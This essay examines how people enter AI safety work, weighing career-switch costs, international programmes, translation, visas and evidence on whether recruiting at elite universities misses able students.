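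Security skills are useful for preventing theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and protecting the computers it runs on. MATS now has a separate track for this work. The Long-Term Future Fund approved $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start an organisation that demonstrates AI hacking abilities, partly because he had already worked in information security, including at Anthropic. Statistics is useful for evaluations, where a researcher has to decide how many test runs are enough and whether a difference between two models is real. Statisticians usually still have to learn how to train and run large models, which courses like ARENA teach.

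Policy experience is scarce. Interviewees told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials actually make policy. They said people mostly learn this by working in government. 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* lists people with policy experience among the hardest to find, along with potential chiefs of staff and Mandarin speakers. A civil servant with ten years at a regulator may therefore have experience that few new Stanford graduates can offer, whatever university she went to.

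A mid-career newcomer may still have trouble getting employers to see the value of her earlier experience. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* who was moving into the field after more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said people in AI safety made incorrect assumptions about newcomers' previous fields.

Advice differs on how much experience people need. 80,000 Hours says ten years of experience aren't necessary and that "you often just need to be agentic and willing to skill up". MATS's interviewees wanted people who could work with little supervision from the start, and expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. The interviewees are probably the better guide for applicants, because they were describing whom they would hire, while 80,000 Hours was writing for people it wanted to encourage.

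### What the move costs

Moving into safety research can take over a year. People applied to ARENA's autumn 2025 round in June and heard back in late July, and those accepted finished the full-time course of up to five weeks in early October. MATS lasts 12 weeks, and over 80% of its fellows get into a London extension of six to twelve months. Someone who did all three without a break would spend about 10 to 16 months in training and temporary research posts.

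A software engineer on $150,000 a year would earn about $34,600 in 12 weeks. MATS pays fellows $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over the same period, and provides housing and meals. A year of independent research at 70% of her salary would mean earning $45,000 less, plus whatever she had to pay for health insurance and the taxes an employer normally covers. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more for this reason.

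Most doctoral students would earn more at MATS than on their university stipends, and few have a mortgage or children in school. A 45-year-old engineer with both might do the research equally well but be unable to afford to spend a year trying it.

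## Researchers from outside the English-speaking world

Researchers outside the English-speaking world write a large share of the papers on AI safety, but they rarely appear in lists of staff at safety organisations. About 12% of English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an author at a Chinese institution, yet McAleese's list of technical organisations includes only one Chinese group. Programmes in France, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa now train newcomers closer to home. These programmes are small, often work through their country's best-known universities, and have published little about what their alumni did later.

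### Language, prestige and distance

Newcomers can be outsiders because of the language of the country where they studied, because few people abroad have heard of their university, or because they live far from the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Some face only one or two of these barriers. A student at Tsinghua University in Beijing studies in Chinese and lives far from both hubs, but employers everywhere know her university. A student at a little-known university in east London speaks English and lives near the UK AI Security Institute, but employers don't think to recruit from her university. The University of Queensland, where Ryan Kidd of MATS studied, teaches in English and is well respected, but it is very far from London.

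The remedies differ too. Translated reading would help a Japanese student who struggles with English, but it would do little for a law student in Nairobi, because Kenyan universities teach in English. She is more likely to need a visa, a plane ticket or a nearby employer, as are most students in South Africa, India and Singapore.

### Safety papers by country

The fullest count of AI safety articles by country is *AI safety*, a set of tables from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a very large database of academic work. ETO credits an article to every country where an author's organisation is based. It also counts highly cited articles, meaning the top tenth of each year's articles by citations.

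| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share of the country's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19% |
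| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 100 | 10% |

China's articles were as likely as America's to be highly cited. Singapore had 165 highly cited articles. It wasn't among the ten countries with the most articles, so those 165 were at least 18% of its total. India's output grew fastest by far, but few of its articles were highly cited, perhaps partly because so many are recent.

Carnegie Mellon produced the most articles of any organisation (646), followed by Tsinghua (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Seven of the top ten organisations were universities, but only three of those (MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) were among the Centre for Effective Altruism's focus universities.

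These numbers come from a very broad definition. ETO's earlier edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 40 for each person in McAleese's headcount. ETO warns that its model sometimes flags articles that aren't about safety. Many of the authors presumably wouldn't call themselves safety researchers.

The shares also move too much between editions to show a trend. The American share of articles was 30% in the earlier edition and is 21% in the newer one, while China's is 12% in both. The earlier share implies about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), which is more than the newer table has for a later period in a fast-growing field. ETO probably changed its model, its database or the way it calculates shares. The American share of highly cited articles was 58% in the first edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*,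 then 44%, and is now 30%, though some of that fall may be real.

All three editions cover only articles with an English title and abstract, so they miss work published solely in Chinese, and ETO doesn't estimate how much. In *The state of global AI research*, which covers all of AI, ETO says only that Chinese organisations' counts would likely be higher if articles in Chinese were included. China would need about 5,050 more safety articles, a 75% increase, to match the United States. The number of missing technical articles is probably much smaller than that, because researchers who want to publish at the main machine-learning conferences write in English. More could be missing in law, standards and policy, where the readers are often Chinese officials. The same filter would exclude articles in Japanese, Korean or Spanish that have no English abstract.

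English-language headcounts miss many researchers outside the English-speaking world. Tsinghua has the second-highest number of safety articles of any organisation in the world, but McAleese's technical list leaves it out.

Like other affiliation data, ETO's figures record where authors work and not where they studied.

### What happened to Mathematical Olympiad contestants

A country that produces few papers might still have many able people. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) looked for them in mathematics by tracking all 4,710 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils try to solve six hard problems for up to 42 points. All contestants in a given year face the same problems, so their scores are roughly comparable across countries. The study used mathematics databases to find each contestant's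 doctorate, papers and citations up to 2015.

Each extra point a contestant scored was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and 2.6% more papers. But among contestants from the same year with the same score, those from low-income countries (India and Vietnam, for example) were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to earn a mathematics doctorate, and about half as likely to earn one from one of the world's top ten mathematics departments. They also published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations. The gap in papers was 19% for lower-middle-income countries and 8% for upper-middle-income ones.

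Agarwal and Gaule somewhat overstate the largest percentages. They measured the differences in logarithms and read the results directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small differences. Proper conversion reduces the 34% to about 29%.

Agarwal and Gaule could not identify the cause. Pupils in poorer countries may train harder for the contest because a medal can win them a university place, in which case their scores would overstate their ability, but the authors note that richer countries presumably have better training camps. Contestants from poorer countries may also care less about mathematics for its own sake, have worse universities at home, or need to earn money sooner. Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely than those from richer countries to turn up in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs, so there is no sign that they had moved to another field.

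If contestants from low- and middle-income countries had done as well as their equals from high-income countries, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers and 17% more citations. The estimate leaves out people whose teachers never entered them for a contest. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but 48% of the contestants.

Agarwal and Gaule's study gives good reason to think that a count of successful safety researchers from poorer countries understates how many people there could do the work. The size of the gap they found is much less likely to apply to AI safety. The contestants left school before anyone offered an online safety course, and contest problems are very different from testing a language model. The study also counted only mathematics, so a Vietnamese medallist who became a machine-learning engineer counts as a loss in its data, although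 an AI safety employer would be glad to hire her. And it compared rich countries with poor ones, so its results don't show whether language puts a French or Japanese student at a disadvantage.

### Programmes in France and Latin America

The French non-profit EffiSciences started an AI safety unit in 2022, and *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, describes its first year. Its most successful activity was ML4Good, a ten-day camp in the countryside for 16 to 20 people. Participants learned to build a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, and spent the evenings on safety reading and talks. The first two camps took 36 people at about €900 each, and 16 of them were "highly involved" in the field afterwards.

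EffiSciences counted studying, writing blog posts and helping to run courses as being involved, so the figure of 16 is not a count of jobs. The organisers estimated that the camps had added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time people who would not otherwise have been working on AI safety, at a cost of roughly €4,400 per full-time equivalent. They made this estimate soon after the camps, and it covered only the following months.

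EffiSciences also taught a course for university credit in a master's programme that it calls the country's most prestigious for AI, and at two of the *écoles normales supérieures*, among the most selective institutions in France. Forty students attended, and five of them (13%) were looking to learn more afterwards. The figure for the camps was 44%, but people who give up ten days for a camp start out keener than people who need course credits.

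The course recruited from a national elite, even though a top-15 list would class these students as outsiders. Recruitment was still concentrated, but in another country. The camps were more open because applicants did not need to attend a particular university, and the foreign applicants impressed the staff when they opened the next camps to other countries.

ML4Good has since become a separate organisation. *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) lists camps in France, Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy, and ML4Good ran one in Singapore in September 2025. According to its early 2025 job description, *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, it had held 11 camps, which at 20 people each would be about 220 participants. Alumni had gone on to places including the European AI Office, the French Centre for AI Safety and internships at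 Redwood Research, and many had entered programmes such as MATS. ML4Good doesn't say how many went to each.

ML4Good held its first camp outside Europe in Brazil in mid-2024. It says the camp led people to start or revive AI safety groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil, including one at the University of São Paulo. That is Brazil's best-known university, so here too the first campus groups are forming where a foreign recruiter would probably have looked first.

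### Programmes in Kenya and South Africa

ILINA, a research programme in Nairobi, takes undergraduates and recent graduates from anywhere in Africa. Its 2024 call for applications offered a 12-week seminar, in person or online. Fellows then worked on a project with a mentor for at least 20 hours a week over about three months. Projects could be about AI, pandemics or animal welfare. Some alumni had gone on to other fellowships, including one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but the call includes no figures for admissions or outcomes.

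ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, took his first law degree at Strathmore in Nairobi. He then took a master's at Harvard and began a doctorate at Cambridge, according to his LawAI staff profile, *Cecil Abungu*. He is one person, but his career suggests that even someone running a local programme may have needed to attend a famous university.

In South Africa, 24 people attended Condor Camp, a training camp for talented students, in November 2024. According to the organisers' report on the funding site Manifund, eight of them applied for entry-level positions, including Anthropic's fellowship. All eight passed the first screening and about two advanced to later stages. Participants also founded the first AI safety groups at Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, two of the country's leading universities. One group had four members and the other had two.

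A more selective programme, a fellowship in cooperative AI, ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the programme accepted ten fellows, about 1% of applicants. They came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, and had mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other well-known institutions. By June 2026 the fellows had produced posters and prototypes, but it was too early to know how their careers would develop.

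The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship was harder to get into than Oxford. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, written while applications were open, advertised applicants from Oxford and Stanford alongside African researchers who had already published at leading conferences. The organisers promised at least 30% of the places to people from South Africa, which gives local applicants some protection. But a programme that accepts one applicant in a hundred will probably pick people whom other programmes would also have wanted.

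These programmes publish their participants' countries and employers but not their universities, so nobody can calculate how many came from outside their own country's elite universities.

### Language and translation

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy sought people to translate articles, videos and forum posts on AI safety, effective altruism and related subjects from English, or to supervise professional translators. It listed 13 languages as examples. By March 2023 it was most interested in Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, because few people had applied to work in them. Commenters were surprised that the list had no Indian languages and suggested adding Mandarin. The funder was open to Hindi. It had also said that outreach in some languages carried political risks, without naming them.

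By November 2023 Open Philanthropy had made around 40 translation grants worth about $950,000. It then stopped funding part-time projects because its team was too small to manage so many, and asked for people who would work on translation full-time and hire others. Its *Funding for Effective Altruism Related Translation Projects* puts the total at about $1,766,000 by April 2025. The recipients included effective altruism organisations in France, Germany, Norway, Japan and Vietnam, and individuals translating into languages including Hindi and Arabic. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how many people read the translations, or whether any of them went into AI safety.

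The plan's main weakness, noted in the original call, is that people who don't speak English find it harder to get involved, partly because of where the jobs and events are. A reader in Hanoi may be persuaded by a translated article and then have no way to take part. But she was also less likely to come across the same ideas elsewhere, so if she does enter the field, the translation deserves more of the credit than an English article would.

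Translation also helps only with the first step. ML4Good teaches all its 2026 camps in English, wherever they are, according to its call for the camps. This is sensible, since the camps mix nationalities and almost every later fellowship works in English too. But a capable Brazilian student with weak English could read a translated introduction and still be shut out of the training that follows. Nobody seems to have counted how many people drop out at this point. Language can occasionally be an advantage, since employers have trouble finding Mandarin speakers.

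### Visas, pay and local jobs

Immigration rules matter little for online courses and remote camps, but they can prevent people from taking up a place at MATS in Berkeley or London. In June 2025 President Trump barred most citizens of 12 countries, including Sudan, from entering the United States. In September he imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for a year, on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers abroad. A large AI company could pay that for someone it really wanted, while a non-profit with ten staff would probably hire someone else. Europeans face a milder problem. A French graduate can work in Brussels without a visa but, since Brexit, needs one for a job in London.

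The Cape Town organisers offered their fellowship partly for researchers facing restrictive visa rules, and one of the ten fellows came from Sudan. Fellows still had to get their own visitor visas. According to the listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the programme would help with extensions but not sponsor anyone. The fellowship also doesn't give fellows the right to work in London or California afterwards.

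Fellowship pay varies widely. ILINA paid each 2024 fellow $3,500 for the whole programme, which is less than Anthropic pays an American fellow for one week. Living costs are lower in Nairobi, but a graduate who could earn a salary there would still have to think hard before accepting. Abungu's team asks donors in Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* for money to raise the stipend to $12,000, in line with other fellowships. The Cape Town fellows received $3,000 a month, plus housing and workday meals.

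Lower costs should make such programmes attractive to donors. A Cape Town fellow cost about $20,500 in total, whereas four months of Anthropic's stipend alone is about $65,000. The Cape Town programme had more than a thousand applicants and room for up to 15 fellows, but in late 2025 its organisers had money for only six.

Jobs near home may be the hardest thing to provide. The organisers of EffiSciences' course said it drew few people into AI safety partly because students wanted internships in France and couldn't find any in the field. At Condor Camp, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 to 8 over the camp, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10, perhaps because they had learned how few paid posts there were. According to an event page, *Reading Group & Discussion*, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a paper on the continent's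 policies, found concrete AI safety activity in only 26.8% of African states.

EffiSciences responded by turning its AI unit into the French Centre for AI Safety, which has since hired some of the camps' alumni. The University of Cape Town now has an AI safety research hub where fellows could apply for further posts. The university lists training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries among the hub's outcomes. Both cities had strong universities and some outside funding. A student in a country with neither would have to work remotely or leave.

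## Whether recruiting at prestigious campuses misses able people

Recruiting only at prestigious campuses misses most able students, because many more of them study elsewhere. It can still be a sensible use of a recruiter's time, since a random student at MIT is much more likely to have the ability for research than a random student at a large state university. The loss to AI safety depends on how exceptional its researchers have to be and on whether able people at other universities enter the field without being recruited.

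The argument for concentrating on a few campuses rests on four premises:

1. Able students are much more concentrated at a few universities than anywhere else.
2. The ability that gets people into those universities also makes them good at safety research.
3. Organisers can reach able students more cheaply there.
4. Able people at other universities will find another way in, so the field loses few of them.

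Little of the evidence on these premises comes from AI safety. Most comes from American college admissions, studies of professors' careers, and a long argument within effective altruism about whether the movement is too elitist.

### Density and count

Density is the share of a university's students who meet a given bar, and count is the number who do. Suppose a selective university has 6,000 students and a public one has 40,000. Scores on a test of research ability follow a bell curve with the same spread at both, but the selective university's average is one standard deviation higher, so its average student outscores 84% of the students at the public one. How many students at each university clear the bar depends on how high it is.

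| Bar, above the public university's average | Selective university | Public university |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 3,000 (50%) | 6,350 (16%) |
| 2 standard deviations | 950 (16%) | 910 (2.3%) |
| 3 standard deviations | 137 (2.3%) | 54 (0.14%) |

At the lowest bar, the public university has twice as many able students as the selective one, although they make up only a third as large a share of its student body. At the middle bar, the two universities have nearly equal numbers. At the highest bar, the selective university has two and a half times as many, and their share of its student body is 17 times higher.

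*Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* applies the same reasoning to academic hiring. Researchers had earlier found that top-ranked universities produced two to six times as many professors as lower-ranked ones, and took this as a sign of unfair hiring. But when very few candidates get jobs, small differences in average productivity between universities can produce a gap of that size even if hiring is fair. The model doesn't show whether hiring was fair, but it does show that a university can supply six times as many professors without its students being anything like six times as good.

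The table compares one selective campus with one public university. If a country has five such public universities for every selective one, those five together have 270 students above the highest bar, against 137 at the selective one. A recruiter who can work on only one campus should still choose the selective one, because she will have to talk to far fewer people to find a suitable one. A funder deciding between campus groups and online courses needs to know what share of all able people attend elite universities. If that share is small, the high density of able students at Harvard is no reason to spend less on courses that anyone can take.

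### What test scores suggest

American test scores suggest that prestigious universities enroll only a small share of able students, at least if the bar for ability is not extreme. In 2022 a recent Georgetown graduate, whom five more prestigious universities had rejected, compared colleges across the country by their students' scores on the SAT, the main college entrance test. At about 50 colleges, at least a quarter of the students had scored as well as the median student at Harvard or Princeton (1510 out of 1600). At the University of Maryland, which ranked 59th and accepted about half of its applicants, a quarter of the students had outscored Harvard's bottom quarter. Maryland has about 30,000 undergraduates and Harvard about 7,000, so roughly 7,500 students at Maryland and 5,250 at Harvard scored that high.

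He also checked how top students from his old high school, a good public school in a wealthy area, fared when they applied to Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT and Stanford. He included applicants from 2018 to 2021 whose test scores were in roughly the top 0.5% nationally. Yale accepted the largest share, at 24%. If the five universities had decided independently, about 58% of these students would have got at least one offer, but he guessed that the real figure was nearer 35% because the universities look for similar things. One school is a tiny sample, and students at poorer schools may well have done worse.

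Some strong students never apply to elite private universities, or can't afford them. The University of Texas at Austin has about ten times as many students as Rice, the most selective private university in the state, and costs a Texan about $40,000 less. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist there who has also worked on AI safety, says that almost every year he meets undergraduates he would have been "thrilled to have at MIT". Cody Rushing, an AI control researcher, was an undergraduate at Austin.

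The main objection to all this is that the SAT isn't hard enough to identify exceptional people. At Georgetown, the student at the 75th percentile scored only 20 points below the equivalent student at the top-scoring colleges, a difference of about two questions out of 154. Many students get close to full marks, so the test can't separate very good students from future Fields medallists.

National competitions are harder than the SAT, and their best performers seem much more concentrated at elite universities. One critic of the SAT comparison knew about 40 people who had attended Olympiad training camps or reached the finals of research contests, and all but one or two had gone to top-ten universities. That is a poor sample, since people at elite universities mostly meet each other, but the pattern is what one would expect from the bell curves. The critic also estimated that in any four year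 groups, 5,000 to 10,000 young Americans are good enough at some academic subject to stand out nationally.

Even so, most students at elite universities don't meet this standard. The eight Ivy League universities, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago together have something like 80,000 American undergraduates. Even if all of the 5,000 to 10,000 attended one of these twelve, they would make up only 6% to 13% of their American undergraduates. An organiser at Harvard still has to pick out the exceptional students.

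Nobody has established how high the bar for ability should be in AI safety. Kairos and 80,000 Hours both assume that a few people do a very large share of the valuable work, which favours setting the highest bar and therefore recruiting at elite campuses. But the field also needs people to build test environments, run evaluations and maintain code, and many students at Maryland could probably do these jobs well.

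### Where prize-winners and founders studied

Another way to find out where exceptional people come from is to check where those who have already succeeded were undergraduates. Participants in the same debate did this for winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and founders of private companies that reached a value of $10 billion.

| Group | Top US university | Other US university | University outside the US |
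|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Fields medallists, 2002–2022 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 32 Turing Award winners, in the 20 years to 2022 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 97 company founders | 19 | 32 | 46 |

The Fields figures suggest that a recruiter seeking outstanding mathematicians should look mostly outside the United States. Maryam Mirzakhani studied at Sharif University in Tehran and Terence Tao at Flinders University in Adelaide, so a recruiter who visited only the Centre for Effective Altruism's focus universities would not have met either as an undergraduate. Both then did doctorates, at Harvard and Princeton, where a group that approached doctoral students could have met them.

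Of the 22 Turing Award winners who were undergraduates in the United States, 16 attended universities outside the top ten. The top ten still had more winners per student, since they educate under 1% of American students but account for 27% of these winners. Three of the ten winners who were undergraduates in other countries attended Oxford or Cambridge.

The result for company founders was similar overall, but younger founders were more concentrated, with half of those under 35 in the United States having been to MIT or Stanford. Talent may have become more concentrated over the past few decades, as universities began to recruit nationally. A Stanford degree and Stanford friends also make it easier to raise money, so the figure may overstate how good Stanford students are at starting companies.

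The analysis of Turing Award winners and founders concluded that the results justified a considerable focus on top American universities. The analysis of Fields medallists concluded that the bigger lesson was that most people with outstanding mathematical talent are not American and do not go to the United States as undergraduates. Each conclusion fits its own data, but Turing Award winners generally graduated decades ago, and recruiters want to know where the best 20-year-olds are now.

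### What elite universities select for and what they add

A university's graduates may do well because it chose people who would have done well anywhere, or because it gave them something they couldn't have got elsewhere. Recruiters should care which is true, because they benefit from the university's good selection, but if they recruit someone who didn't go there, they have to provide whatever it would have added.

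Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, separated the two effects for the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges whose undergraduates are counted above. They linked admissions records covering 2.4 million students to tax returns and test scores. Less than half a percent of Americans attend these colleges, but their graduates make up more than 10% of chief executives at the 500 largest companies, a quarter of US senators, and three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the last 50 years.

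Highly selective private colleges don't admit students purely on academic ability. A student from the richest 1% of families is more than twice as likely to attend one as a middle-class student with similar test scores. According to Chetty and colleagues, two-thirds of this gap arises because the colleges admit rich applicants at higher rates. Preference for the children of alumni accounts for 46% of that admissions advantage, higher ratings for extracurricular activities and other non-academic qualities for 30%, and the recruitment of athletes for 24%. Rich applicants had no such advantage at highly selective public universities.

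None of these three factors predicted better results after college, but test scores and academic ratings did. The study also found that Ivy-Plus colleges turned down many applicants from low- and middle-income families who had strong chances of success. So a recruiter who wants academic ability would do better to look at it directly than to rely on a college's name, which also reflects family background and sporting talent.

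Chetty and colleagues measured what Ivy-Plus colleges add by comparing applicants admitted from the waiting list with applicants on the same list who weren't. This comparison is fair only if the colleges weren't picking the better candidates. The economists checked this and found that applicants admitted from one college's waiting list were no more likely than the others to get into a different Ivy-Plus college. The choice therefore seems to have depended on chance and on particular needs, such as a musician for the orchestra, and the applicants who weren't admitted were probably just as able.

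Chetty and colleagues found that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a good public university had little effect on average earnings but made a student 60% more likely to reach the top 1% of earners, a figure they later revised to 50%. It also nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and roughly tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. The last result is partly circular, because they defined prestigious firms as those that employ unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally high wages.

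If the findings carry over to AI safety, they support recruiting at prestigious campuses more strongly for policy than for research. A Yale degree and contacts probably help someone who wants to influence Congress, so a recruiter at Yale reaches people with better prospects in policy. Researchers need to be good at finding problems and testing answers, and the study didn't measure that skill. It also left out nearly all international students.

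### Whether training or workplace explains scientists' output

Professors' careers are a closer comparison for safety researchers. The best scientists come disproportionately from famous universities, at least by the time they begin publishing. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* found that 47 of 100 prominent researchers across eight fields had been at a top-25 university during the five years after their first publication. Only about 0.6% of all researchers are at one. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* reports that about a fifth of American universities trained 80% of US-trained professors.

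People who train at famous universities usually go on to work at good ones too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two places. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to do so in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*. They collected the publications of 2,453 professors from all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They compared pairs of professors who were alike in age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral experience but differed in where they had trained or where they worked.

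Where professors worked, rather than where they had trained, explained how much they published. One comparison paired professors at similarly prestigious universities. The one with the more prestigious doctorate published no more papers in the first five years of the job but received about 300 more citations. The other comparison paired professors with similar doctorates and similar early records. The one hired by the more prestigious university published about five more papers over the five years and received 344 more citations.

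Way and colleagues then tested explanations for the advantage of prestigious workplaces. Prestigious departments hired people who had published slightly more, but a ten-place rise in the rankings was associated with only 0.28 extra papers over the previous five years. They also didn't keep a smaller share of their new professors than other departments did, so they weren't raising their averages by dismissing unproductive ones. That left the working environment as the most likely cause.

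Using records of nearly 79,000 professors, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) found in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* that elite universities have more funded doctoral students and postdocs, and that professors with larger groups publish more. The number of papers that professors wrote without group members did not increase much with university prestige.

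*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports a similar result for people who trained abroad. On average, foreign-trained professors in the United States wrote 0.09 more papers a year that ranked in the most-cited 1% than U.S.-trained professors did. That difference almost disappeared among professors at the same university, in the same field, at the same rank and in the same year. Within those groups, foreign-trained professors still published about 0.9 more papers a year overall, so a foreign doctorate was no handicap among people who had been hired.

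All of these studies are a weaker guide for recruiters because they left out everyone who failed to become a professor. Someone with a doctorate from a little-known university may have had to be better than her rivals to get that far. Prestigious training also helps people get good jobs, as Way and colleagues point out. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that graduates of elite departments published more at the start of their careers, although their later growth depended on where they worked.

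Citations may also exaggerate differences in quality. According to *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, researchers at elite institutions in six scientific and technical fields published 8.5% more papers than others over the first 15 years of their careers but received 62% more citations. Both figures are before adjusting for coauthors. Some of the citation gap must reflect better work, but some probably comes from having better-known colleagues.

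Like computer science, safety research relies on equipment and colleagues, though a beginner at Anthropic gets computing power and experienced supervisors rather than doctoral students. If the workplace matters as much as it does for professors, an able graduate of a little-known university should do about as well as a Stanford graduate in the same job. But the studies compare doctoral programs, while recruiters choose among undergraduate campuses. Nobody seems to have tested whether the undergraduate campus predicts good safety research.

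### What the 2023 survey says about reach

Campus groups have reached many of the people now working in the field. The best evidence is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, reported in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The survey asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Most were working on risks from AI or other global catastrophes, or seemed likely to.

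| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

University groups were the most common answer, and 16 times as many people named one as named the online course. However, the way the survey was done weakens this as evidence for campus groups. The funder, Coefficient Giving, found respondents informally, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, so it was more likely to hear from people whom the existing groups had helped. It had also paid for many of these groups, and respondents knew who was asking. 60% of them named a programme or organisation that the funder's team supported. Coefficient Giving says it tries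 to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

The online course was also very new. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and the course had only about 500 places in 2021 and 2022. Five of those participants, about 1%, appear among the respondents. University groups, with 82 respondents, would have the same success rate if they had reached about 8,200 students. They could easily have reached more, since effective altruism groups had been running at many universities for roughly a decade, but nobody seems to have published a figure. People who took the course in 2022 had also had barely a year to become someone the funder would invite.

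The course probably influenced some people who named a campus group instead. Harvard's AI safety group taught the same syllabus, and someone who read it there with new friends would naturally name the group. Some people may also have named the course when a group influenced them, since some online students presumably heard about the course from a campus group.

Survey respondents also named sources they could have found from anywhere: 80,000 Hours, the online course, the two main discussion forums and the writings of seven authors together received 200 mentions, compared with 82 for university groups. Each respondent could name four things, so the 200 mentions may come from far fewer than 200 people. Still, by this measure, these sources were at least as useful as a place at a particular university.

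In some of the career histories Asya Bergal published alongside the survey, a campus group seems to have made a real difference. At Cambridge, Neel Nanda was fairly sure he would go into finance. Friends from the effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed his mind, and he now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, says students in Harvard's group kept reminding him to apply for things. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks being around people at Oxford who took the subject seriously may have saved her about six months.

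Nanda is a strong example because he had a good alternative and would probably have taken it. Students at elite universities often have offers from banks and trading firms, so persuading one to work on AI safety is more likely to add someone to the field. But Ryan Kidd of MATS ranks the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland as the top influence on his career. The 25% figure doesn't distinguish between groups like his and groups at Harvard.

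### Organising at the University of Mississippi

Running a campus group mainly takes an organiser's time, and the clearest account from a less selective university is discouraging. A student at the University of Mississippi, which has roughly 20,000 undergraduates, started an effective altruism group there and spent five to ten hours a week on it. He put up posters, spoke to classes totalling 150 to 200 students, ran a stall at the welcome fair, and got the university to pay for pizza. The group appeared in the honours college newsletter. About half of the regular attendees came from the debate club. He never found another organiser, and attendance collapsed before the end of the second semester.

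From what he had heard, students at more prestigious universities joined readily and some volunteered to help run things. He guessed that the proportion of students likely to become involved is 5 to 20 times as high at those universities. If he is right, such a university with 6,000 students would have 1.5 to 6 times as many of these students as Mississippi.

He gives serious caveats himself. He had only three semesters left and a thesis to write, the pandemic arrived soon after he began, and he thought he might not have been good at organising. He hadn't heard of the short introductory courses and weekend retreats that other groups relied on. He based his comparison with Ivy League universities on other people's stories, which are more likely to be about groups that succeeded. The Mississippi group was for effective altruism in general, and a group about AI might attract people who wouldn't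 come to a discussion of charity.

Georgia Tech's AI safety group had a more encouraging result, with 15 placements in one academic year, but Georgia Tech is much more selective than Mississippi and has many engineering students. The two cases suggest that dividing universities into Harvard and everywhere else is too crude. A group probably needs enough technically strong students to replace its leaders every couple of years, and a few dozen universities outside the usual lists must have that many.

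Prestigious universities also benefit from having students who ask for help. In Singapore, the local effective altruism organisation would have supported a group at any secondary school that wanted one, but the only group came from one of the top schools. If confident students at famous universities are more likely to apply to the Pathfinder Fellowship, this open programme could end up supporting much the same campuses as before.

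Donors should also consider how much recruitment a campus already has. The twentieth organiser at Stanford is likely to meet students who have already heard of AI safety several times, which is unlikely for the first organiser in Warsaw. The density figures don't account for this, so even the campus with the most able students in the country can be a poor place to spend additional money.

### Whether able people elsewhere find their own way in

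The last premise is the hardest to test, because surveys don't include people who never found their way in. The open influences that respondents named in 2023 are some evidence that people do find their way in. Similarly, a German effective altruist says that Germans mostly discover the movement online. In his view, Germany has no elite universities, so organisers can't go to one place and expect to find many talented students. That may also mean that many able Germans never come across the movement.

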